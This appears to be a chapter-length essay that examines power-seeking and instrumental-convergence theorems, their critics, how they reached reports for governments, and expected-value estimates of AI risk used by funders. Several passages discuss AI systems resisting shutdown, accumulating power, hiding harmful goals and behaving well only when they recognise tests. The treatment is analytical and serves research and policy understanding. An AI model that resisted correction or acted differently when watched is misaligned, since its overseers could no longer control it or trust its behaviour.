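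There is less sign that the theorems changed anyone's mind about the danger. In a passage Thornley quotes, Yudkowsky complained that his 2017 essay "has not sufficed to teach" the people he was arguing with. Thornley's critic stopped treating the theorem as a sufficient argument years ago, but still sees plausible reasons, none of them based on coherence, to expect AI systems to pursue goals. Levine, too, bases his warnings mainly on competitive pressure and on systems people do not understand. The theorem mostly affected how readers like these stated the claim.

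Thornley and his critic came to agree about the mathematics but still disagreed about whether the earlier writers had made an error. The critic thought that nobody should expect an English summary of a theorem to list every assumption, and that the important omission was the premise that an AI will have goals at all. Thornley thought that leaving out the completeness assumption had misled people for over a decade, although anyone could have discovered the problem by looking up what the theorems state. A reader might well reject either assumption, so a summary for officials would have to include both.

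## Power-seeking theorems and their path into reports for governments

An official cannot use coherence theorems to judge whether to fear an agent, because an agent that maximises expected utility could still want almost anything. The instrumental convergence thesis goes further, holding that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, including power. For example, a robot that fetches coffee and one that makes paperclips both have to stay switched on to do their jobs. Steve Omohundro argued for a version of this thesis in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, both mostly in words rather than mathematics. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun suspected them of projecting human instincts onto machines.

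*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tried to clarify the dispute with proofs. Alexander Turner was then a doctoral student at Oregon State University. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, published the paper in 2021.

### Four end states and 24 ways to reward them

The proofs concern a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a finite number of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. The agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is very close to 1, the optimal policy depends almost entirely on where the agent ends up.

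Suppose a patient robot must choose one of four states and stay in it forever. One state is shutdown, and the other three, an office, a garden and a workshop, require the robot to stay on. We know nothing about its rewards, so we draw all four independently from the same distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so there is a 75% chance that the best one requires staying on.

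Turner and colleagues replaced this chance with a count. Suppose the four rewards are 10, 6, 3 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four states. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and another state gets it in the other 18. The set of these rearrangements is the reward function's orbit. In the paper, a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it is true for at least as many rearrangements as the opposite claim is. Because an even split would pass this test, the paper also proves conditions under which the opposite claim does not hold for "most" reward functions.

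If a developer assigns the 10 to shutdown, her robot switches itself off. The count is about the 23 other ways she could have assigned the same numbers, 18 of which produce a robot that stays on.

One corollary covers any state in which an agent can remain forever. If the agent can reach other such states, then for most reward functions, staying in any particular one does not give the best long-run average reward. This applies equally to shutdown and to one spot on the office floor. Under most reward functions, a robot will not stay on that spot forever, though it may well walk across it. But the robot cannot leave shutdown, so if it prefers to end up elsewhere, it has to avoid shutdown altogether.

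### Power as average attainable value

The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s,

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward an agent can expect to collect from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can no longer control it. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

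A robot that has shut down receives the same reward R at every step, so V* is R/(1 − γ) and the expression reduces to R. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its power is 0.5. For a robot in a hallway that leads to the office, the garden and the workshop, the expression reduces to the largest of three rewards, which averages 0.75. With n end states to choose from, power is n/(n + 1).

An agent's best route can bypass the state with the most power. In an early forum post, Turner suggested something close to the claim that agents head for that state, but he soon corrected it after Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah, who later became a co-author, pointed out the problem. Suppose a student can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career and still allows college afterwards. Trade school has more power than college (0.75 against 0.67), but in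 two cases out of three the best career is one that college leads to, and a student who wants it has no reason to go to trade school first. An appendix to the final paper proves that seeking power can be a detour of this sort.

In the discussion at the end of the paper, Turner and colleagues went well beyond the theorems. They wrote that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, "if physically possible", and conjectured that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. But they warned that the results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The theorems assume that agents have optimal policies and see the full state of the world, which is rarely true of trained systems. Turner and colleagues also acknowledged in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and in the discussion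 that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

### An earlier theorem about taking resources

In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published theorems about an agent that moves resources between regions of the universe. Thorstad restates them in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). An agent that does not care about a region will strip it of resources whenever they are useful elsewhere and extracting them yields more than it uses up. An agent that does care about the region will still strip it if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in that region.

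Suppose an agent can move resources between two regions, one unit for one unit, and humans live in only one of them. If the agent values a unit at 1 where humans live and at 3 elsewhere, it gains 2 for each unit it moves away from them. If it instead values a unit at 5 where humans live, it moves resources towards them. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objected that the theorems give no reason to expect a value of 1 rather than 5, since designers choose the values.

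Benson-Tilsen and Soares had a second worry, which remains even if an agent gives our region a high weight. An agent with strong preferences about our region would rearrange it to suit them, and they may not match ours, which are complicated. Thorstad answered that this is a claim about how well machines can learn human preferences, which the theorems do not address. He seems right, but the theorems do help answer one common reassurance. Anyone who expects a powerful and indifferent machine to leave people alone has to explain why taking their resources would not be worthwhile for it.

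### Twelve ways of counting sheep

Thorstad's best-known objection to the later theorems is an example he calls Dreamland. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) replaces the single shutdown state with a network of harmless ones that the agent can move between but never leave. In each, it does something like counting sheep. If we put 12 such states into the robot's choice, only three of the 15 end states lie outside Dreamland, and the chance that the best one is the office, the garden or the workshop falls to 20%. Dreamland also has a power of 12/13, or about 0.92, compared with 0.75 for the hallway, so a robot that goes there to count sheep forever is seeking power by the paper's definition.

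Thorstad offered defenders two replies. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case engineers have an easy remedy. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are similar and value them similarly. Thorstad had some sympathy with the second reply, but it gives up the method of counting states, which the argument about shutdown relied on.

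The second reply also changes the probability. If the dream states are so alike that they share a single reward, they count as one state, and the chance that the robot does best by staying out returns to 75%. But the office, the garden and the workshop may be alike too.

| Description of the robot's choice | Independent rewards | Chance that the best state lies outside shutdown or Dreamland |
|---|---|---|
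| Shutdown and three rooms | 4 | 75% |
| Twelve dream states and three rooms | 15 | 20% |
| Twelve dream states sharing one reward, and three rooms | 4 | 75% |
| Twelve dream states sharing one reward, and three rooms sharing another | 2 | 50% |

The robot and the building are much the same in every row. The rows differ in how finely the modeller divides up the possibilities, and no measurement of the robot can determine the right choice. A forum critic gave an extreme example by adding a log of the agent's past actions to the description of each state. Every sequence of actions then leads to a different state, even if the actions achieve nothing, so all states have equal power. Turner agreed that this was possible, and that most goals would then favour no particular behaviour unless we restrict which goals count. Shah had made much the same point about coherence arguments, since any behaviour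 fits some utility function over whole histories.

Engineers do not usually describe a robot's world by its full log, and there may be good reasons to describe it by rooms and objects instead. Anyone who relies on the theorem has to give those reasons, because the choice of states is part of the bridge premise.

### Rearrangements that could have happened

An agent acts on the rewards it has, regardless of what it would have done with shuffled ones. Thorstad therefore read the theorems as being about luck. On this reading, if a robot's rewards lead it to shut down but most rearrangements of them would lead it to refuse, then slightly different training could easily have produced a robot that refuses. This follows only if training could have produced the rearranged rewards.

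Thorstad gave the example of a man who can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values gives a man who prefers robbery. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 lowers the share of rearrangements that favour helping from a half to a quarter, but the extra options do not make a decent man more likely to harm her.

Developers have had less success shaping machines than parents have had shaping children, and Thorstad discusses several failures. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. An agent that had learned to harvest trees where they were common cut down whole forests elsewhere.

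These failures support the worry that training can instil the wrong goal, but they don't look like random rearrangements. The second agent came to value keys, which had been associated with success in training. A theory of which goals a system acquires would have to start from such associations, which might make resistance to shutdown either more or less common than the count suggests.

Thorstad thought that systems trained on most of human writing would make fewer mistakes of this kind. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would infect every living person with tumours to find a cancer cure faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The model could recognise the problem, but its answer is poor evidence of what such a system would do when acting on its own. Thorstad acknowledged that a system with harmful goals would have reason to hide them.

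### From useful to catastrophic

Even if most goals favour staying on, the argument for disaster needs several more steps. Thorstad distinguished three claims: that power would help an agent achieve many possible goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future. Thorstad would find money useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

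A defender can answer that a reward function already includes everything the agent cares about, so an agent with Thorstad's scruples would have a low reward for robbing banks. That is correct, but the outcome then depends on the rewards again, and the theorems are designed to assume nothing about them. The theorems also compare staying on with shutting down, and do not measure how much power an agent will take. An agent devoted to saving whales is seeking power in the paper's sense when it keeps its options open, even if this harms no one.

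The philosopher Dmitri Gallow approached the question through decision theory instead of Markov models. Thorstad reports that Gallow, assuming little about what agents want, found only that they tend to keep options open, preserve their present aims, and leave less to chance. He did not find a general tendency to seek power over others. Disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to deal with. But a tendency to preserve present aims is worrying by itself if it leads a system to resist correction, and developers have more reason to test this result than any other in Gallow's work.

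### Agents that fall short of optimal

Trained systems are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, looked for a property weaker than optimality that would lead to the same result. They considered decision procedures with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. They call a procedure retargetable if every setting that leads to an outcome in some small set can be rearranged in n ways that each lead to an outcome in a larger set. No two of the rearranged versions can be the same, even if they come from different settings. Then within each orbit (all the rearrangements of a given setting), at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller one.

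The robot satisfies this condition with n = 3. Whenever shutdown has the highest reward, we can swap its reward with that of the office, the garden or the workshop. We counted 18 rearrangements for staying on and six for shutting down, exactly three to one.

A procedure that ignores its rewards and picks an end state at random also qualifies, because it stays on three times out of four. It has no goals, so "seek" is a strange word for what it does. The theorem is more general than the earlier one because it requires less of the agent, but for the same reason, satisfying it is weaker evidence of a motive.

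Turner and Tadepalli illustrated the idea with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player crosses deadly rooms to collect treasure. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never got out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could send it anywhere else. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, could find its way around the level, so changing the rewards would change where it went. They speculated that better algorithms are generally easier to retarget, and that this is why people find them useful. If so, the tendency to keep options open would grow as systems improve, and its absence from weak systems would not show that stronger systems will lack it too.

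They also listed cases in which their results would not apply or would be no cause for concern. The AI might share human interests, people might be unable to retarget it, or a change of setting might alter only its immediate actions and not the final outcome.

Neither paper explains which goals training produces. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár took a step towards this in 2023 with *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assumed that an agent learns a random goal from among all those compatible with the rewards it received in training. They proved that such an agent is likely to avoid being shut down when it faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation.

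A simplified example shows how this can happen even to a developer who trains for shutdown. Suppose training teaches the robot to value shutdown at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a new building it finds three rooms that training did not cover, so we draw their values at random from the same scale. The chance that at least one is worth more than 0.9 is 1 − 0.9^3, or 27%. With 30 such rooms and the same training, it is 96%.

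The result depends on the draws being independent. If the robot learned during training to value any room in which it disobeys people at less than 0.5, and it does the same for new rooms, none of the 30 would lead it to disobey. The example does not show whether trained systems generalise in this way.

### Tarsney's partial defence

Christian Tarsney accepted much of the criticism but thought the original idea was partly right. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he replaced Markov processes with decision trees, in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. He assumed that the agent maximises expected utility, although he doubts the coherence arguments for this assumption. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he used a random utility function in which each outcome is as likely as any other to receive a given value and no pattern of values is ruled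 out.

Tarsney gave several definitions of power within this framework and showed that each describes something useful for most goals, though to different degrees. He also proved that neither power nor any other goal of this kind can rank all the options an agent might face. In many situations, therefore, knowing that power is useful does not help predict what the agent will choose.

It is easy to construct a case where we can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals. In one such case, option 1 lets the agent choose between outcomes A and B. Option 2 lets it try for C, D or E, but half the time it fails and gets F. If the agent wants exactly one of the six outcomes and does not care about the rest, option 2 is better for four of the six possible goals. If it only wants to avoid one outcome, option 1 is better when that outcome is F, and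 the options are equally good otherwise.

The difficulty disappears when one option lets the agent bring about any outcome it likes, because no goal is better served by another option. Tarsney concluded that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. People fear these agents most, so the criticism does not remove the worry. His conclusion also limits what we can learn from today's systems, because a model that ignores small opportunities to gain influence might still take a very large one.

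Tarsney was unsure how much weight to give the argument for catastrophe as a whole, partly because he did not know how hard it would be to train unwanted tendencies out of a system.

### How the result travelled

Forum readers interested in AI risk followed the work from its first version. In March 2022 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave a talk to a student group at Harvard and later posted it as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. He cited formal results as one reason for concern, saying one can basically show that, for a large class of objectives, a system has a strong reason to reach states that give it many more options. He recommended the work but did not explain how Turner had counted the objectives.

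A commenter asked Carlsmith whether he understood the main theorems and knew which environments they covered. The commenter had the impression that "very few people do", even though the work had been highly praised. In a longer exchange, the same commenter complained that readers had to absorb about 20 definitions, each building on others, before they could tell what the theorems meant. Some of the theorems also do not apply where the agent can undo its choice. If a robot can look into the garden and come back, it can still go to the office afterwards, so counting the options each choice leads to is less useful for predicting which it will make.

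Turner and colleagues had conceded part of this. They called the symmetries that some of their theorems need "hard-to-satisfy" and noted that irregular chance events can prevent another theorem from applying. But a listener at Harvard would have had to read the paper closely to learn this.

Turner sometimes made stronger claims than the people who cited the work. In the abstract of a doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) wrote that since most agents' goals conflict with ours, a deployed agent "would very probably resist correction". The theorems do not establish this, because they concern the share of rearranged reward functions. Getting from that share to "very probably" requires assuming that developers are about as likely to produce one rearrangement as another.

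Turner already had doubts about part of this framework. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he called maximising an objective an unnatural or improper frame for designing safe AI, and cited the power-seeking paper as part of the reason. He later decided that the paper itself rested on a mistake. Reward adjusts a system during training, but the trained system does not necessarily pursue it. The paper's 2021 abstract described agents pursuing "the objectives we specify for them", which a revised copy changes to "their objectives". When Turner announced the sequel, he admitted he had feared that sharing it would only make the confusion worse.

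By March 2024 Turner's criticism was much harsher. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner 2024), he worried that activists and lobbyists in Washington were basing some of their proposals on unsound arguments. He regretted having misdirected thousands of hours to the theorems, and in a footnote he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". His main target was a different argument, that training will probably produce an AI that schemes against its developers because there are more possible schemers than honest systems. He thought this argument shared a fault with his own papers.

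Turner illustrated the fault with a neural network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers after training on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. A function that fits those 992 could give any of 19,999 answers to each of the other pairs, so functions that add correctly are a tiny share of those that fit the training data. Someone who counted functions would therefore wrongly predict that the network would fail on nearly every new sum.

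The example refutes the rule that training produces whatever is most numerous, but it does not show that trained agents accept shutdown. Training favours some patterns over others, and "finish the task" is an easy pattern to learn. An agent with that goal has a reason to stay on until it has finished, however many other goals are possible. Turner also said that the essay did not cover systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents. Companies now train many such systems, so an official who cites the essay as a general reassurance would overlook its limits, much as others overlooked the limits of the theorems.

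### What the scientists told governments

Two months after Turner's essay, Bengio and colleagues published their interim report, which included the caveat about randomly chosen goals. The full report of January 2025 made the criticism more specific, adding that key models wrongly treat all the ways a system might generalise from its training as equally likely. Krakovna and Kramár had made an assumption of this kind, and the network that learned to add is a counterexample to it.

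An official who read both editions would therefore have been better warned than someone who read only Turner's thesis abstract or heard Carlsmith's talk. Writers who cited coherence theorems had often left out such warnings.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie's findings would lead us to expect the opposite. In *Inventing Accuracy*, his 1990 study of nuclear missile guidance, he found that the engineers who produced figures for accuracy knew how uncertain those figures were. People who relied on the missiles but had not made the measurements were more confident, while people committed to rival weapons, such as bombers, were doubtful. MacKenzie called the dip in uncertainty among users a certainty trough.

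If responses to the theorems had followed this pattern, Turner would have been cautious, Carlsmith and Bengio's group confident, and Thorstad doubtful. Thorstad fits, and so does Carlsmith to some extent, since his summary left out conditions stated in the paper. But Turner's thesis made more confident claims than the reports for governments, and he became one of the strongest critics only later. People who work closely on something see its weak points, but a doctoral student who has spent years proving theorems also has reasons to think that they matter.

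Bengio's group may not count as users in MacKenzie's sense. An Air Force officer needed the missiles to be accurate, whereas the 75 experts, some of whom disagreed about the danger, had to agree on a text. If just one of them asked whether goals are really random, that would have been enough to get the caveat included. The assumption was also easy to find, because the paper defines "most" explicitly and explains the weakness in a footnote next to the definition.

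MacKenzie's trough may still exist further from the source, among ministers' staff and campaigners who read a summary of the reports. Turner believed that unsound arguments were reaching Washington, but he did not show that anyone there had relied on these theorems. A fair test would compare such readers' estimates of the danger with those of people who have read the proofs, since one chain of documents cannot confirm or refute a claim about how confidence usually spreads.

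### From proofs to observed behaviour

When the interim report appeared, a theorem was among the more definite results anyone could cite about machines resisting control. The summary of the February 2026 edition relies on observation instead. It reports that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control but are improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It has also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The United Nations scientists' finding about resistance to shutdown also came from observation.

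Observing how systems respond to shutdown provides better evidence than counting reward functions because it does not require assuming that goals are random or deciding how many states represent shutdown. The systems observed are ones that companies have built, with whatever goals training gave them. But an official also needs to know why a system resisted shutdown, since the remedy depends on the cause. The system might have resisted because it could not finish its task if switched off, as the instrumental convergence thesis suggests. It might also have imitated stories about rebellious machines or misunderstood an instruction.

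Researchers can separate these explanations by varying what the agent loses by being shut down. Suppose a model interferes with shutdown in 30% of runs when its task is unfinished and in 2% when the task is complete. The unfinished task would then explain most of the resistance, and developers could try rewarding the model for stopping when told. If the two rates were about equal, they would do better to look at what the model had read. Researchers cannot derive either rate from the theorems, but they can use the idea behind them to decide which comparison to make.

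A model's ability to recognise tests makes their results harder to interpret. Suppose a model would resist shutdown half the time in real use, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those. It would then resist in half of the remaining tests, or 5% of the total. Anyone who reports 5% as the risk in real use relies on a bridge premise too, that the model behaves the same way when it thinks nobody is testing it.

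## Expected-value calculations and formal research before funders

An official who knew exactly how often AI systems resist being switched off would still have to decide how much to spend on preventing it. Grantmakers make such decisions every year, and some compare projects by expected value, much as the walker decided about the umbrella. They have applied this reasoning to the danger from AI as a whole and to funding requests from mathematicians who want to study it.

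### A hundred million lives from one multiplication

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, supposed that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, the number of future lives is

10^9 years × 10^9 people ÷ 100 years per life = 10^16

An existential catastrophe, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, could mean the loss of all 10^16 lives. Lowering the probability of such a catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8, therefore saves 10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives on average, or a hundred million.

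Nearly all of the hundred million lives come from the 10^16 figure. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, the same reduction in risk saves 80 lives. The rest depend on the moral premise that a life has the same value whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Bostrom stated this premise openly and adopted it for simplicity. He chose the 10^−8 to be absurdly small, not as an estimate, and gave no evidence that any particular project would achieve it.

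He also gave a version in which future minds run on computers, which allows 10^52 lives. He gave this figure a 1% chance of being right and considered reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. He wrote that this reduction is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. But 10^52 × 10^−2 × 10^−20 is 10^30, so the published figure is too small by a factor of ten billion. The correction doesn't affect his argument, because either number is far larger than anything a charity could otherwise achieve.

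The direction of the change in risk matters much more. Suppose a project has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by 10^−8 and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected gain falls from 100 million lives to 2 million, and if the chances are reversed, the project has an expected loss of 2 million lives. Bostrom made a similar point about ordinary charity. He thought that saving a billion people would almost certainly matter more for its side effects on existential risk, good or bad, than for the lives themselves. A funder who accepts the calculation therefore has to know whether a project raises or lowers the risk, even when the effect is too small for anyone to measure.

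Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series of posts on how people have inflated such estimates, begins with Bostrom's calculation. One way to do this is to assume that a world that avoids one catastrophe will avoid all later ones. Bostrom reported that people who had studied the question typically put the total risk for this century at 10% to 20%. If every century carried a 10% risk, humanity would last ten more centuries on average. At a billion lives per century, the reduction of 10^−8 would then save 100 people instead of 100 million. The danger may be temporary, as a defender can reply, since a wiser or more widely scattered civilisation would be harder to destroy. But to last a billion years on average, humanity would need to reduce the risk to about one in ten million per century and keep it there.

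Some critics reject the whole style of reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal punishment is a reason to believe in God. Under such reasoning, any imaginable danger becomes everybody's top priority if the stakes are large enough. Bostrom himself called his principle of maximising the chance of avoiding catastrophe a rule of thumb, and said that people have other moral ends.

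A better reply from people who worry about AI is that they do not think the probability is tiny. If there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone now alive, and a research programme would remove one hundredth of that risk, the programme would save 8 billion × 0.05 × 0.01 = 4 million lives on average, without counting future people. This argument does not rely on astronomical numbers, but somebody has to justify the 5% and the one hundredth.

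### Six probabilities and their product

The best-known source for a figure of 5% is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote at Open Philanthropy. He broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. He tried not to rely on models of utility maximisation, so doubts about coherence theorems do not affect the argument much. The last two columns of the table show every estimate shifted by ten points, capped at 100%.

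| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand the uses of power | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
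| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| All six | 5.1% | 1.6% | 12.7% |

Few people could say whether their confidence in such a premise is 40% or 50%, but when all six estimates move together, the answer changes by a factor of eight. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave an even wider range, from about 1% to about 40%. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and in May 2022 he added a note that it had risen above 10%. A funder who had used the original figure would then have had to at least double the expected benefit of every project on the list.

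Multiplying stages can also bias the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", and Carlsmith discussed it at some length. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Someone who ought to be 99% sure of each of six premises, but puts each at 90%, will get 53% instead of 94%. People also forget that each premise's probability should assume the earlier premises are true. If two premises each have a 50% chance and are always true or false together, their joint probability is 50%, but someone who treats them as independent will get 25%. And the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false, for instance because a system of some other kind seeks power. Carlsmith therefore regarded his product as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two.

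He had two answers to the charge of bias. First, he said that some events require many things to happen, and that a forecaster who guesses the final probability directly can easily overlook this. Second, he tried the argument with three premises instead of six, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. This check was weak because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six, as he more or less conceded.

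Others have reached lower figures by handling the uncertainty differently. Bates estimated the risk at about 1.6% in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a prize contest about AI forecasts. Bates argued that averages mislead when estimates of the stages differ by orders of magnitude, and that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. That may be right, but a funder who calculates expected value needs the average. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 25%, the overall probability of disaster is 13%.

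Carlsmith defended the numbers mainly because they help people disagree productively. If he had written only that the risk was "significant", a critic who thought safe systems would be fairly easy to build might have agreed without noticing that her own estimate was lower. With the table, she can change the third estimate from 40% to 10%, which lowers the total to 1.3%. Another critic, who thinks humanity would almost never recover after a trillion dollars of damage, can change the fifth from 40% to 80%, which raises the total to 10.3%. By comparing their changes, the critics can see which estimates they disagree about.

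Readers can also use the table to update the estimate. Anyone who now regards the first two premises as certain can set both to 100%, which raises the total to 9.9%. However, the later estimates depend on the earlier ones. Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40% partly because fifty years is a long time to learn how to control such systems. If the systems arrive forty years early, that reason is much weaker, and the reader should probably raise the third estimate too.

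### Whether governments should use such forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should not use estimates of the probability of AI causing human extinction at all. Insurers can base probabilities on past accidents, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact from physics and records of smaller impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and politics will develop. Estimates of AI risk therefore rest on personal judgement. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, a quarter of the AI experts still put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while half of the forecasters put it at 0.38% or less.

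Narayanan and Kapoor argued that nobody could use forecasters' track records to detect a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. They compared a forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event with one who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. They calculated that, under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better.

The figure of a hundred million forecasts depends on the two forecasters in the example answering different questions, which means that most of the difference between their scores comes from luck. If they answered the same questions, somewhat more than 100,000 would be enough, or somewhat more than 1,000 if all of them concerned events with a probability below 1%. Gross exaggeration takes even fewer forecasts to detect. Suppose both forecasters consider the same 300 unlikely events, and one gives each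 a 1% chance while the other gives each a one-in-a-million chance. If none of the events happens, there is reason to doubt the first forecaster's figures, because they implied only a 5% chance of that result (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). A policymaker who read that the test would take a hundred million forecasts would probably not think to ask whether the forecasters were answering the same questions.

Their stronger objection to track records is that someone who has done well at forecasting 300 unlikely events in politics or sport may have no special skill at predicting what a superintelligent machine would do.

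They were most concerned about legitimacy. A government that restricts the release of AI models takes something from the people who would have used them, so it owes those people reasons they can examine, and an unexplained forecast of 10% is not such a reason. They did not object to companies and other private decision makers using such forecasts, so they would presumably accept a foundation spending its donors' money based on one.

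Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that numbers are much use for communication. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. They thought that figure was about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist. Khan's remark suggests that a percentage can mislead even a senior official, although the national security officials in the 2017 experiments became more cautious when they read percentages.

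One reader of the essay pointed out that uncertainty about the risk is also a problem for the essay's own policy advice. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, but it is hard to see how they could know this if nobody can estimate the danger. They also advised governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies should also do some good if it is high. Carlsmith had made the related point that people who try to influence the future are often betting on some view of it, even if they refuse to state a forecast.

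Another reader noticed that a policymaker needs to know how far a measure would change the probability of doom, which an overall estimate does not show. Bostrom's calculation did not show this either. Carlsmith's table can help a little, because an official can ask which premise a measure would affect. If compulsory testing lowered the fourth estimate from 65% to 52%, for example, the total would fall by a fifth, to 4.1%. Nobody can check the 4.1%, but trials could show how often testing catches a system that seeks power.

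### A funder reviews the theorems

When MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky helped found, needed money, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) had to decide how valuable formal research was. MIRI had concentrated since 2013 on "agent foundations", the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and choose. In 2016 Open Philanthropy published a frank account of its assessment of this work.

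MIRI submitted five results that it considered among its best. Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers to review them, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Paul Christiano. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. One of its programme officers spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from one paper on computer-generated proofs. The advisers considered the results as a whole to be about what they would expect from an intelligent graduate student working without a supervisor for one to three years.

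The advisers separately considered whether the theorems, even if correct, were relevant. Most did not think solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for making AI safe. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's systems.

Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year and instead gave $500,000, which MIRI announced as its largest grant so far. It gave the money because few other people were working on the problem, MIRI had described it early and clearly, and MIRI's staff had spent a great deal of time on the review. These reasons had little to do with the theorems. Open Philanthropy also worried that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the subject, so it could not assume that the money would reduce the danger.

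MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If MIRI was right, their verdict was weak evidence of the work's quality, and the funder had no obvious way to tell whether MIRI had made progress, since only the people who had written the mathematics could judge it quickly.

A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous yearly amount. The main new evidence was one reviewer's praise for MIRI's work on "logical induction", which had been among the five results but was unpublished during the first review. The work describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. For instance, it might give a 10% chance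 that a distant digit of pi is 7 until it has time to compute the digit. MIRI's researchers proved that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against these probabilities while risking only a limited sum.

The theorem has no bearing on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so it should not change any of Carlsmith's six estimates. Open Philanthropy did not claim otherwise. It treated the reviewer's praise as evidence about MIRI because the reviewer was an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in safety, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was so enthusiastic. Its advisers' opinions on balance still left it sceptical of the research, but it was now more confident that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

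An expected-value calculation can justify a funder in paying more for research that it still expects to fail. Suppose the funder gives the research a 2% chance of success, and success would be worth 40 times the cost. The expected return is 0.8 times the cost, so the grant is not worth making. Now suppose a reviewer who is three times as likely to praise research that will succeed as research that will not praises this project. Her praise raises the chance of success to just under 6% and the expected return to about 2.3 times the cost, so the funder should make the grant even though the research will probably fail.

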